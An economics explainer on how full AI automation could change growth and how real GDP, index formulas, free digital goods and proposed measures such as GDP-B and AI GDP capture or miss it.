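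The present economy would also need years to change its composition. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the path from today's US economy with consumption held at its current level. Electricity output takes about four years to double after full automation and another two to double again, and the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. He calculates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. He thinks this is possible within a decade or so of full automation.

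Binder partly agrees with Pal about GDP. He doesn't convert his forecast into GDP, because machines that make everything would upend the prices needed for the conversion. But his calculation depends on the tables behind GDP, which BEA compiled as part of the national accounts. It adds up steel, cranes and electricity at 2017 prices.

### What could slow it down

All of this depends on full automation. Binder says that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. He allows that they may be right, but considers this a claim about technology, not economics. A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* by Moorhouse (2026) commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. This criticism is fair, because calculations about self-reproducing machines can't show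 when engineers will be able to build them.

**Tasks that only people can do.** Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. The 20-fold figure matches the weak-links model when tasks can't substitute for one another, but it assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task. If that task were maintaining chip-making machines, few of the freed workers could do it without years of training.

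**Minerals and energy.** Mining is only about 1% of US output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need two to three times as much capital per tonne as the economy expands, which would barely change his result. Building up an economy four times today's size, however, would largely exhaust oil reserves. With factories running round the clock, switching to solar panels and batteries would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 years to about 1.5, and switching to nuclear power would lengthen it to 1.4. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the four hours of battery storage he assumed were far too little, and Binder agreed in a reply under *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

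Another reader thought doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle, because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to deliver. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so investors could make up for delays by spending more. But he accepted that a bottleneck inside a larger sector might not show up in the tables.

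The amount of computing needed to replace each worker is also very uncertain. Binder's central estimate is that a server costing about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, could replace more than a hundred workers, but he takes this from a range spanning four orders of magnitude. If the true requirement were 100 times higher, the same server would replace about one worker. Binder argues that computing costs would fall quickly enough to make this a temporary problem.

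**Permits and regulation.** The review *Explosive growth from AI automation* weighed nine arguments against explosive growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive, but left open how strictly governments would regulate. Binder expects regulation to slow automation without stopping it, because investors would build in a neighbouring state if one US state banned robots, and countries that refused robots would fall behind those that allowed them. This argument works well for factories, whose products can be shipped, but not for houses, hospitals or railways, which are useful only where people need them. If a city refused building permits, its housing would stay scarce however cheaply robots could build.

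**Demand.** One of the LessWrong readers asked who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that rival powers could absorb any amount of output in an arms race, which would count as growth but hardly as abundance. People who want no more goods already have plenty, so lack of appetite is a weak objection to abundance itself. Lack of income is a stronger one, because if the owners of the machines received nearly all the income and shared little of it, most people could not afford to buy more even if factories had the capacity to supply everyone. Binder shares this worry, and argues that governments that no longer needed citizens as taxpayers or soldiers could ignore them.

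The total amount of land would not prevent abundance. By Binder's figures, covering all the world's land with solar panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, so generating the 18 terawatts the world uses now would take about 0.3% of that land. An economy ten times larger would need 3% if it used the same amount of energy per unit of output. But if power use doubled every year from today's level, it would exceed 6,000 terawatts in less than nine years.

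Some things stay scarce by nature. The economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods in 1976, because what matters is having them when others do not. Suppose a town has 1,000 households and 100 homes with a sea view. If robots made every household ten times richer in ordinary goods, there would still be only 100 such homes, and the same households would probably outbid the others for them at about ten times the price. Places at a famous university, original paintings, political power and other people's attention are scarce in the same way. The Baumol effect would also make human childminders and musicians expensive relative to manufactured goods. Even if food, clothes and furniture were almost free, some people could still be unable to afford to live where they wanted.

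### What would show that abundance had begun

How much housing, food, energy and health care a typical household can buy with its income is a better test of abundance than falling prices alone. Incomes could fall as fast as prices, and Binder expects an automation boom to raise the prices of physical goods at first. Abundance would mean rapid growth in purchasing power for all four, including those that cheap computing has done little to make more affordable. If this purchasing power grew by 10% a year, it would double in about seven years. US hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation over the past year, and at that rate it would take about a century to double.

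Other signs should appear earlier. If Binder's model is right, output of machinery and metals would double within months of full automation, and electricity output would grow by about 19% a year, enough to double in four years. Factories wouldn't need to hire many more people to do this, so manufacturing productivity, which fell by 0.1% over the past year, would rise sharply.

For robots, the most useful figure would be how many hours they work without human help for customers who have no stake in the manufacturer, especially if those customers keep ordering more. Robots doing much of the work in robot factories would be even stronger evidence, because growth compounds when robots help build more robots.

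Abundance in knowledge work would show up as a fall in what clients pay for finished projects, which can lag far behind the fall in the price of AI itself. Mazeika and colleagues measure this with "autoflation", the percentage by which the cost of their whole set of projects falls when clients use the cheapest method that works for each one. If autoflation approached 100%, the kinds of remote work they tested would be close to free.

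## What real GDP means when prices collapse and new goods appear

Binder expects full automation to change prices drastically. That would affect real GDP because statisticians use prices to add up quantities of unlike things, such as tables and haircuts. In an ordinary year, using this year's prices rather than last year's makes little difference, but it makes a large one if some prices collapse while others rise, or if people start using things that did not exist a year earlier. This dependence on the choice of prices is the best technical argument for the obsolescence claim, and economists have developed it far more fully than Pal or Musk.

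### Which prices to use

A quantity index measures growth by valuing two years' output at the same prices. Write p for a good's price, q for its quantity, 0 for the earlier year, 1 for the later year and Σ for the sum over all goods. The standard formulas are:

*Laspeyres = Σ(p₀ × q₁) ÷ Σ(p₀ × q₀)*

*Paasche = Σ(p₁ × q₁) ÷ Σ(p₁ × q₀)*

*Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)*

The Laspeyres formula uses the earlier year's prices, and the Paasche formula uses the later year's. The Fisher formula, which BEA uses for US GDP, takes the geometric average of the two.

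Suppose an economy produces only two goods. Machines make good A, such as software, and people provide good B, such as home care.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good A (quantity × price) | 50 × 1 = 50 | 100 × 0.1 = 10 | 200 × 0.01 = 2 |
| Good B (quantity × price) | 50 × 1 = 50 | 60 × 1.5 = 90 | 60 × 1.6 = 96 |
| Nominal GDP | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Real growth, Laspeyres | | 60% | 10% |
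| Real growth, Paasche | | 25% | 1% |
| Real growth, Fisher | | 41% | 5% |

Nominal GDP does not change in year 1, although the economy produces more of both goods. At year 0's prices, output grows 60%, from 100 to 100 + 60 = 160. At year 1's prices, output grows 25%, from 50 × 0.1 + 50 × 1.5 = 80 to 100. The Fisher formula gives √(1.60 × 1.25) ≈ 1.41, or growth of about 41%.

Both 60% and 25% are valid. The Laspeyres figure values the extra software at a price nobody pays any more, and the Paasche figure values it at a price so low that it barely counts. Swapping prices and quantities in the formulas gives the matching price indices. The Fisher price index for year 1 is 0.71, and multiplying it by the Fisher quantity index of 1.41 gives 1, which matches the unchanged nominal GDP.

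In year 2, output of A doubles again but real GDP grows by only 5%, because A's share of spending has dropped from 50% to 10% and is falling towards 2%. Producing 10% more of B would have added about 9 points to growth, almost twice as much as doubling A did. A third doubling of A, at a price of 0.001, would add about 1%. This is the Baumol effect within the index. As A becomes abundant, GDP persists but comes to track B, which is still scarce.

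Collapsing prices alone do not break the formulas. If every price fell by 99%, all three would give the same growth rate as if prices had not moved, because only relative prices matter. The formulas also work when some prices are exactly zero, as long as other things still have prices. If A became free in year 2, growth would still be about 5%, and A would have no weight from then on. The formulas fail only if everything is free, because the Paasche index is then zero divided by zero. That is unlikely, because some things are in fixed supply, such as homes with a sea view and places at famous universities. But if people ended up spending most of their money on such things, real growth would fall towards zero however much software and furniture machines produced.

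### Chaining

To measure growth over several years, BEA compares each year with the one before and multiplies the results, a method called chaining. In the example, chained growth over the two years is 1.41 × 1.05 ≈ 1.49, or 49%.

Statisticians could instead value every year's output at the prices of one base year. But output in the example grew by 160% at year 0's prices and by 22% at year 2's prices, so each change of base year would change the growth rates recorded for past years. Old prices also give absurd results for anything that has become abundant. If the oceans turned into orange juice, growth at the base year's prices would be enormous, although people could drink only a little more juice than before.

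Chaining keeps the prices recent and doesn't rewrite past growth. It would still exaggerate a change as sudden as the one in orange juice, because the Fisher formula partly uses the previous year's prices. Chained growth also depends on the path prices and quantities take between the first and last years. If the Fisher formula compares year 0 directly with year 2, growth is 78%, not 49%. *A geometrical imaging of the real gap between economies* (2017) describes the usual check, the circularity test, which requires a chained index to return to 1 if prices and quantities end up exactly where they started. The formulas that statistical agencies use generally fail this test.

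*Violation of Invariance of Measurement for GDP Growth Rate and its Consequences* (2015) uses a simple model of three islands to show how large the effect could be. Each island has two sectors, both of which become 19 times more productive over 98 years. The islands start and finish with the same output but take different routes. Chained real GDP grows 19-fold on one island, 31-fold on another and 8-fold on the third, or between about 2% and 3.5% a year. The error can go in either direction, so nobody could correct for it without knowing the whole route.

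### Trammell's argument that real GDP is not a quantity

The economist Philip Trammell, who wrote the review of growth models with Korinek, thinks the problem goes deeper than the choice of formula. He told Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity". Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, starts from the definition of growth that chaining approximates:

*real growth = the sum, over all goods, of (share of spending × growth in quantity)*

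He shows that this total behaves like a quantity if everyone has the same tastes and divides their budget the same way however rich they are. Economists call such tastes homothetic. Higher real GDP then always means people are better off, and the order in which goods improve makes no difference. But people's tastes are not homothetic. Trammell points out that Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does.

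In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and food output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People can eat only so much, so they spend a growing share of their income on music. Once music makes up 80% of spending, real growth is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%, and it keeps falling towards 1%.

If one economy's real GDP grows at 5% a year for fifty years and another's grows at 1.8%, the first ends up 11.5 times larger than it began and the second only 2.4 times larger. Yet the second economy has just as much food as the first, and music as well. If the musicians then stopped playing, the two economies would be identical again, but the second would still have lower real GDP, because it grew more slowly while the music lasted and losing the music counted as a further fall. This would happen even if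 statisticians measured every price and quantity perfectly.

GDP has nevertheless been a good guide to prosperity, and Trammell explains why. At any one time, countries with higher GDP can afford more of the goods that exist, so people there usually live better. A boom year usually brings more of everything than a recession year. Over centuries, both technology and GDP have risen. But these patterns don't show that GDP can rank possible futures. In another example, an economy could invent any number of goods, with the output of each growing more slowly than that of the ones before. With n goods, long-run growth is 5/n per cent, so each extra invention makes people better off but slows growth.

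He gives two reasons something like this could happen in practice. Researchers who have to improve more kinds of goods can give less attention to each. New goods also start out expensive, so producers make few of them and learn slowly how to make them more cheaply.

Trammell also describes an economy in which every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, as digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* already are. People then spend their money on newer goods that are still scarce, just as readers buy new books. Production of each good explodes only after people have stopped spending money on it, so real growth stays constant forever. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, uses a similar idea to explain the past, showing that a steady flow of new goods can produce stable real GDP growth without an exponential rise in quantities.

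These examples prove that GDP can grow slowly while what people can have increases enormously, but they don't show how likely that is. Trammell acknowledges that many recent goods, such as semiconductors, have grown faster than old ones, which raises measured growth. His forecast for an automated economy covers an extremely wide range. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, which he takes as evidence that machines could copy themselves at enormous speed. But he sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply permanently limits GDP growth before that happens, and thinks it about as likely as not that growth never exceeds roughly ten times its current rate.

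A government could therefore raise real GDP growth by making people worse off. If natural beaches took up most spending and were limiting growth, a ban on renting them would remove them from GDP, and growth would speed up again.

### Horses and smartphones

New goods also make it hard to compare living standards across long periods. In his talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines an economy, named after the Golden Horde, whose only consumer good is horses. People there can ride horses, drink their milk and use their hides. More horses make them better off, but only up to a limit, which Trammell thinks is below the living standard of a middle-class American today. Real GDP doubles whenever the number of horses doubles, so with enough horses the Horde would have a higher real GDP than the United States.

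In a simple version of his model, someone who has c units of a good gets 1 − 1/c units of wellbeing from it, so no single good can provide more than 1. A thousand horses give 0.999 and a million give 0.999999. Someone with two units each of ten different goods gets 10 × 0.5 = 5. If every good has the same price, the owner of a million horses consumes 50,000 times as much as that person but has about a fifth of the wellbeing. Consuming more of the existing goods brings people closer to a limit on wellbeing, and each new kind of good raises that limit by 1.

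Many economists would reply that statisticians have overestimated inflation. Nordhaus suggested correcting for new goods by finding the income at which people would be just as happy without the new good as they are with it. Trammell answers that for some goods there is no such income. If a smartphone or a course of antibiotics does something that horses cannot do, no number of horses will make up for not having it, so no inflation rate can convert incomes between an economy with that good and one without it. For the same reason, Trammell would not expect 80 times as much of what Italians could buy in 1500 to match what people have now, even if consumption today is said to be 80 times what it was then.

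Trammell makes an exception for new products that are only variations on old ones. A loaf twice the usual size does nothing that two ordinary loaves couldn't, so ordinary price adjustments handle it well. The argument therefore depends on how many new goods are really new, which Trammell does not measure directly. His premise about horses is also an intuition, though it has some historical support. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives the example of Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich and died of an infection in 1836.

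According to the abstract of Trammell's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), models that ignore new products typically understate how much growth benefits people. Trammell and Charles Jones, who also developed the weak-links model, have since tried to measure the benefit without using real GDP. They use the value of a statistical life, which economists work out from how much extra pay people want for dangerous jobs. If workers want $1,000 a year to accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. People who enjoy life more should give up more money to stay alive, whether their lives have improved because of new goods, better health or greater freedom. The formula is:

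*growth in lifetime wellbeing = growth in the value of a statistical life + rate of impatience − interest rate*

For the United States between 1940 and 2024 this gives 6.0% + 1.0% − 4.7% = 2.3% a year, so lifetime wellbeing rose about sevenfold. The usual method, which assumes that extra consumption matters less and less, gives only a doubling.

The new measure is too fragile to replace GDP. The same calculation implies that wellbeing fell by 0.5% a year after 1980, or about a fifth in total, which is hard to believe. The result is also very sensitive to the interest rate. Trammell and Jones report that if the right rate were four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, the measure would show wellbeing falling by more than half since 1940.

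### Free goods

Many digital goods have no price, so they have no weight in any of the index formulas. If someone would pay up to $30 a month for online maps but gets them free, they receive $30 of consumer surplus a month, and their use of the maps adds nothing to GDP. Advertising doesn't account for this surplus. Under the UN Statistics Division's guidance on national accounts, the cost of advertising-funded services appears in the prices of the advertised products. The amount an advertiser pays also depends on how many people see the advert, not on how much they enjoy the service.

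In the 2025 talk *GDP-B*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson compares how GDP and consumer surplus change in different cases. When people buy more cars or haircuts, both rise. When they use free maps more often, consumer surplus rises and GDP does not change. When Wikipedia replaces a printed encyclopedia, consumer surplus rises and GDP falls. The number of photos taken worldwide grew from 80 billion in 2000 to 1.6 trillion in 2021, while the price per photo fell from about 50 cents to zero. Output rose 20-fold if photos are valued at the old price, but it is zero in both years if they are valued at the new one.

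The fall in GDP is often smaller than such examples suggest. Suppose a camera costs $200 and a phone costs $300, and then a $300 smartphone replaces both. Spending on devices falls by $200, but the buyer can spend that money on something else. Statisticians can also count the added camera as a fall in the phone's price, as they already do for improvements in computers. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) explains that the US consumer price index for computers fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018 because it tracks the price of a machine with the same characteristics. The smartphone index has included such adjustments only since 2018.

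### How GDP-B works

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, propose publishing a second measure next to GDP, with the B standing for benefits. It adds to people's income the amount of money they would need to be equally well off without a free good:

*GDP-B growth = (GDP₁ + value of free goods₁) ÷ (GDP₀ + value of free goods₀) ÷ change in the GDP deflator*

They find that value by offering people money to give things up. In their study of Facebook, 2,885 American users chose between keeping the service and giving it up for a month for between $1 and $1,000. To give participants a reason to answer honestly, the researchers told them that they would carry out the choice of one person in every 200 and check whether that person stayed off the site. The median user wanted about $42 to give up Facebook for a month, or $506 a year.

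At $506 per user, Facebook's 202 million American users add $102 billion to 2017 nominal GDP, raising it from $19.39 trillion to $19.49 trillion. Including this amount raises real growth between 2003, before Facebook existed, and 2017 from 28.8% to 29.5%, an increase of about 0.05 percentage points a year.

Another version of the method estimates the lowest price at which nobody would have used Facebook in 2003. Official growth over the period averaged 1.83% a year. If that price was $780 a year, growth including Facebook was 1.84%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer a price of $2,152, which gives 1.91%. They reached it by dropping the answers to the lowest and highest of the twelve offers. Including those answers raises the price to $8,126 and growth to 2.20%. The adjustment ranges from 0.01 to 0.37 percentage points, depending largely on how the calculation treats a few extreme answers.

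Estimates of the benefits of new products are often this sensitive. *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* (2019) compares methods using frozen juice sales and finds that one gives gains about five times as large as another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also taped over the phone cameras of Dutch students and found that the median student wanted €68 to go without a camera for a month. They calculate that counting this benefit would add 0.21 percentage points a year to Dutch growth, but the abstract of the same draft gives 0.63. Neither figure is secure, because the sample was only 213 students.

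Later work covers many more goods. Ten popular digital services were worth $2.5 trillion to their users in 13 countries, about half of it in the United States. By very preliminary estimates, 24 categories of digital goods give the average American about $900 a month in surplus, or 18% of income. Access to ChatGPT was worth $25 a month to the median respondent, about the same as eating bananas. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, tracks generative AI separately and finds rapidly growing benefits, although the value individuals placed on it slipped between March and July 2026.

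### Objections to GDP-B

Some critics object that the surveys measure something other than production, and that Facebook's staff did not produce $102 billion of services that GDP missed. The OECD statistician Paul Schreyer, in *A Note on the Value of Free Services* (2019), suggests that users are the producers, since they combine their own time with a phone and a free app to make their own leisure. Schreyer would record this outside GDP, alongside housework. By his method, according to the UN Statistics Division, Facebook could add as much as 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, four times the GDP-B income estimate. The gap between the two estimates depends on how much an hour of leisure is worth. At $20 an hour, the 240 hours a year that an average user spends on Facebook would be worth $4,800, nearly ten times what the median user asked for to give it up.

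Estimates that stay closer to the normal rules are smaller. Van Elp, Kuijpers and Mushkudiani (2022), in *Free services in the Netherlands*, looked at the workers who produce free services and estimated that the services were worth 2.7 to 4.7% of Dutch GDP between 2015 and 2019. If free services had grown from nothing to 4.7% of GDP in 20 years, annual growth would have been only about 0.2 points higher than the official figure. Even the 18% of income in the American survey would add about 0.8 points a year over the same period.

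Adding up separate answers can also give the wrong total. The American surveys allow for substitutes within a category, such as two map apps, but not across categories. Someone who lost both social media and messaging might suffer much more than the two answers suggest, because each makes up for the loss of the other. An answer about Facebook also assumes that the user's friends will still be on it. Users may also wish they spent less time on some services. In his talk, Brynjolfsson cites a study that attributes 31% of social media use to a lack of self-control.

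GDP-B could also make growth appear to accelerate when it hasn't. Nobody ran these experiments when radio and television were new, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that they can't value those goods retrospectively. Today's growth rate would therefore include free apps, while the rate for 1950 would leave out free broadcasts. Trammell thinks a perfect survey would solve the ordinary problem of valuing new goods. But it wouldn't answer his main objection, because GDP-B would still add unlike things into a single total for people whose spending habits change as they get richer.

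### How much of this is new

GDP has always had these problems. According to City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?*, American consumption of goods rose 10.3-fold between 1900 and 1990 on existing price indices, or 2.6% a year, and 39-fold after fuller adjustment for quality, or 4.2% a year. Once official GDP figures existed, governments still used them to set budgets and central banks used them to set interest rates. Those decisions depend on changes over a few quarters, so uncertainty about how 1990 compares with 1900 has little effect on them.

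This history counts against the obsolescence claim, but less so if AI speeds up the arrival of new goods and the collapse of prices. Economists can measure growth from one year to the next because most goods and prices are much the same in both years. If a century of change happened in ten years, annual growth figures would be about as uncertain as comparisons across a decade of the twentieth century are now, or more so. In the first year of the two-good economy, which is an extreme case, growth is anywhere between 25% and 60%, a range that a central bank would struggle to use.

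Some statistics would still be meaningful even then. Tax revenue and debt as shares of GDP, and the labour share, compare one sum of money with another, so they need no deflator. Labour productivity and TFP do need one, so they would have all the same problems as real GDP. Trammell's argument therefore undermines some of the concepts Pal and Mattin want to discard, but not in the way they expect. They predict infinite productivity growth, which would at least show up in the statistics. In Trammell's examples, machines transform the economy while measured growth hardly changes, or falls.

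Real GDP could grow slowly even if AI transforms the economy, because people might spend their gains on new and slow-growing things. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen, who bet on explosive growth against Moll and Ho, could therefore be right about AI and still lose their $60,000. Statisticians could at least warn of the problem by publishing Laspeyres and Paasche growth next to the official Fisher figure. If the two differed by half a point, the official figure would be as reliable as it is now, but if they differed by 35 points, measured growth would depend mostly on the choice of formula.

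## What national accounts miss about AI today

Publishing several growth rates would warn people when official real GDP had become unreliable, but it would not show how much AI is producing. Several economists who study that question want to keep the national accounts, correct the parts that handle AI badly and publish separate statistics on AI alongside GDP. They agree with Pal and Musk that GDP currently reveals little about AI, but they think statisticians can do much to fix this.

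### Where AI appears in the accounts

The US accounts have no line for AI, according to the BEA paper *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. BEA counts a data centre as construction, the chips inside it as equipment and a household's chatbot subscription as consumer spending. When a firm buys AI services to make something else, GDP doesn't count them separately. AI companies now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's gross output, according to Carollo and colleagues. But gross output, unlike GDP, includes sales of AI services between firms.

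Economists therefore have to piece together what AI adds to GDP. Axios reported that three Federal Reserve Board economists estimated that AI investment, from software to power infrastructure, accounted for about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annualized GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026. That figure already subtracts imported equipment, including 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. The Federal Reserve (2026) note uses South Korean export prices to track the cost of memory chips, because two Korean firms account for about 70% of the world's DRAM, the most common kind of memory.

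BEA may also be missing production that belongs in GDP under the existing rules. Suppose a US company designs a chip, pays a factory in Taiwan $5,000 to make it and sells it to a customer in Japan for $30,000. The $25,000 difference is American value added, but the chip never crosses a US border, so customs records show no export. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-Sized Hole in US GDP Statistics* estimates that such gaps made US growth look about 0.3 points too low over the past year. It adds that the error could approach two points a year by 2028, but only if Nvidia keeps growing at its current pace. Better trade data would fix this without changing the definition of GDP.

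### Estimating AI output from electricity

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) try to estimate total US production of AI. Anton Korinek co-wrote the Anthropic Institute scenarios, and Patrick McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada, which published the paper. Because a given set of chips does more computing the more electricity it uses, they use estimates of data centres' power use to work out how many hours each type of chip must have run. They then multiply those hours by the cost of renting such a chip. The result includes the computing behind free chatbots, which revenue figures leave out.

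| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI compute | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Compute, in millions of Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent | 1.1 | 3.4 | 10.7 |

Compute grew faster than spending because newer chips do more work per dollar. Korinek and McKelvey compared the estimates with data on worldwide chip sales and found that they roughly matched after allowing for the difference in coverage.

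They then assume that companies use half of this compute for inference, which means running finished models for users, and half for training and research. Companies disclose little about the real split. To convert spending on inference into a volume, they build a deflator:

1. They sort AI models into tiers by their scores on standard tests and track the cheapest price per million tokens in each tier on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That price fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens.
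2. Models' answers to test questions became about 2.2 times longer each year, so each answer used more tokens. The price of an answer therefore fell 16-fold (35 ÷ 2.2), or 94% a year.
3. Spending on inference grew 2.4-fold a year. With prices falling 16-fold, the volume of inference grew 39-fold (2.4 × 16).

Most of the 39-fold growth comes from the deflator, and official price indices show no similar fall in prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* for data processing and hosting fell by less than 1% between December 2025 and April 2026. That index covers far more than AI, so the two don't measure the same thing. But with a deflator that flat, 2.4-fold growth in spending would have counted as roughly 2.4-fold growth in output.

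Training output grew almost ninefold a year, because compute tripled and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by about two-thirds. Korinek and McKelvey report growth of about 24-fold for all AI production, which is the simple average of 39 and 9. The Fisher formula that BEA uses would give about 18.5-fold from the same figures, roughly a quarter less, but AI output grew enormously either way.

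Benchmark scores are a greater source of doubt. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between test performance and economic value is uncertain, and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. Customers who choose anything other than the cheapest model in a tier also pay prices that the index doesn't track. If all the measured improvement had passed directly into final goods and services, it would have added 2 percentage points to real GDP in 2024 and 4 in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey give these figures as an upper bound and do not claim that errors in measuring AI noticeably distort headline GDP today.

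### A separate GDP for AI

Korinek and McKelvey propose a second account, called AI GDP. They imagine that every data centre and AI research lab stands on an island that trades with the human economy. The island imports electricity and human labour and exports AI services. Training a new model counts as investment in "model capital", much as BEA already counts research and development as investment. The island's chips and buildings count as both imports and investment, so the two entries cancel out.

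| AI GDP in 2025 | Billions of dollars | Treated as |
|---|---|---|
| AI services | +164.4 | Exports |
| Training and research compute | +109.6 | Investment |
| Electricity | −11.9 | Imports |
| People who build and run AI services | −11.0 | Imports |
| Data-centre staff | −0.4 | Imports |
| *AI GDP* | *250.7* | |

The total equals about 0.8% of US GDP. Ordinary accounts treat a machine as capital that its owners use up in production, whereas this framework treats AI more like a producer that trades with people. Korinek and McKelvey expect that view to become more useful as AI takes on more work, and offer it as a complement to GDP.

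Nominal AI GDP currently adds little information to the estimate of compute spending. Korinek and McKelvey assume that AI services are worth 1.5 times the compute behind them and that the people who build and run them cost 10% of that compute. AI GDP is therefore about 1.14 times compute spending every year and grows at almost the same rate. Records of AI companies' actual sales and margins would make it a real measurement.

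Adjusted for price changes, AI GDP grew about 27-fold in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching $31 trillion in 2023 dollars. That is about as large as the US economy, yet people and firms plainly didn't get that much from AI. The total is so high partly because the calculation values a huge new quantity of AI output at prices from when it was scarce. The growth rate is a reasonable guide to how fast AI's capacity is expanding, but the dollar figure is meaningless as a measure of benefit.

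Korinek and McKelvey argue for measuring AI now because of what could happen later. Economists have repeatedly looked for large errors in how GDP treats computers and the internet, but the errors they found were too small to explain slow productivity growth. Korinek and McKelvey suggest this was partly because those technologies helped people work, so human activity limited the gains. AI might replace people instead. Buyers would then compare its price with a wage rather than with the price of last year's model, and the price might fall more slowly. Growth in AI capacity that GDP had barely registered could then appear in it suddenly.

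A finance ministry that forecasts ten years of income tax from today's accounts would be unprepared for that change, and so would a central bank. Statisticians also need time to prepare, since governments took decades to agree on and implement the rule that counts research and development as investment. Even people who doubt the change will come therefore have a sensible reason to build the measures early.

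### Old classifications and missing prices

Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, focus more on how AI affects the rest of the economy. They argue that official statistics reveal a transformation only after a long delay, because statisticians first have to revise their surveys, classifications and sometimes concepts. If input-output tables had existed during the Industrial Revolution, they would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not that work had moved into factories.

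Existing classifications are too broad to isolate AI. Surveys usually group AI services with other software, and those that ask about AI tend to record whether a firm uses it, not how much it spends or on what. Many firms also get AI inside products such as Microsoft 365, with no separate price. National accounts also miss free use. In May 2025, about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's roughly 400 million weekly users, or about 4%, paid for its standard plan.

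Services that become better or faster are also hard to measure, especially in government, where statisticians often value output at cost. Suppose ten people in a benefits office process 10,000 claims a year, and AI then lets five people process the same number equally well. Valued at cost, the office's output falls by almost half. Coyle and Poquiz argue that better technology could similarly reduce the recorded output of private services such as legal advice and medical triage, even when people are served as well as before. The economists Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura named this output-saving technical change.

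The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for GDP, lists AI as a distinct type of software and treats data as an asset. Coyle and Poquiz welcome this but think statisticians need new kinds of information as well:

| What is hard to measure | What Coyle and Poquiz suggest collecting |
|---|---|
| Better quality at the same price | Performance benchmarks and customer ratings |
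| Prices tailored to each customer | Records of individual transactions |
| Changes in the work within an occupation | Questions about tasks in labour surveys, and data on how people use their time |
| New ways of organising production | Firms' own records, such as how long a product takes to make |
| Work that moves between firms and households | Time spent per task, and shifts between paid and unpaid work |
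| Energy used in other countries | Trade and emissions tables that cover several countries |

Of the measures Coyle and Poquiz discuss, time saved is the most promising. Minutes saved on a tax return or a customer complaint are easier to define than the quality of advice, and past productivity gains have often come from doing things faster. Customer ratings look weaker, because people who get used to a better service may rate it no higher than they rated the old one. AI companies also own much of the best data, and statisticians would get it only under data-sharing agreements. Coyle and Poquiz do not estimate how much any of these measures would change GDP, so their paper is better read as a research agenda.

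### Dark output

*AI Dark Output*, published in May 2026 by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, makes a more dramatic claim about the size of the gap. Its title refers to AI-enabled value that official statistics miss or badly distort. This value takes two main forms. One is substitution, where AI does work people used to be paid for, such as drafting a simple will. The other is new work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as a literature review before every meeting, once the price of a review falls from $2,000 to $2. Value can also go unrecorded when a firm or household starts doing a task itself instead of buying it.

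SemiAnalysis gives the example of a firm that stops buying a $10,000 human-resources service and does the work itself with $10 of tokens. It concludes that GDP falls by $9,990 even though the same work still gets done. To test this, suppose the firm sells $100,000 of products to households, its only supplier is the seller of the service or the tokens, and that seller has no suppliers of its own.

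| | Before | After, with the firm's prices unchanged | After, with the saving passed on to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's sales | $100,000 | $100,000 | $90,010 |
| Cost of the service or tokens | $10,000 | $10 | $10 |
| Firm's value added | $90,000 | $99,990 | $90,000 |
| Supplier's value added | $10,000 | $10 | $10 |
| *Nominal GDP* | *$100,000* | *$100,000* | *$90,010* |

If the firm keeps its prices, its value added rises by the $9,990 that the supplier loses, and GDP does not change. The money moves from the human-resources company and its staff to the buyer's profits, so the labour share falls. If competition forces the firm to pass on the whole saving, nominal GDP falls by $9,990, but households get the same products for 10% less, so the deflator falls by 10% and real GDP is unchanged. GDP would rise once the displaced staff found other work. SemiAnalysis is therefore wrong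 about this example, although a version of the problem occurs with other kinds of buyer.

**Government departments.** If a ministry had bought the service, its running costs would fall by $9,990 and its recorded output would fall with them, as in the benefits office.

**Firms buying software.** Suppose a firm would have paid $10,000 for a custom program that it would use for years. The purchase would count as investment and add $10,000 to GDP. If AI writes the same program inside the firm for $10, and statisticians value it at cost, nominal GDP is $9,990 lower. Real GDP is unchanged only if the price index for software falls by 99.9%. This case could matter a great deal, since SemiAnalysis cites Anthropic data showing that 37% of token use is for computing and mathematical work.

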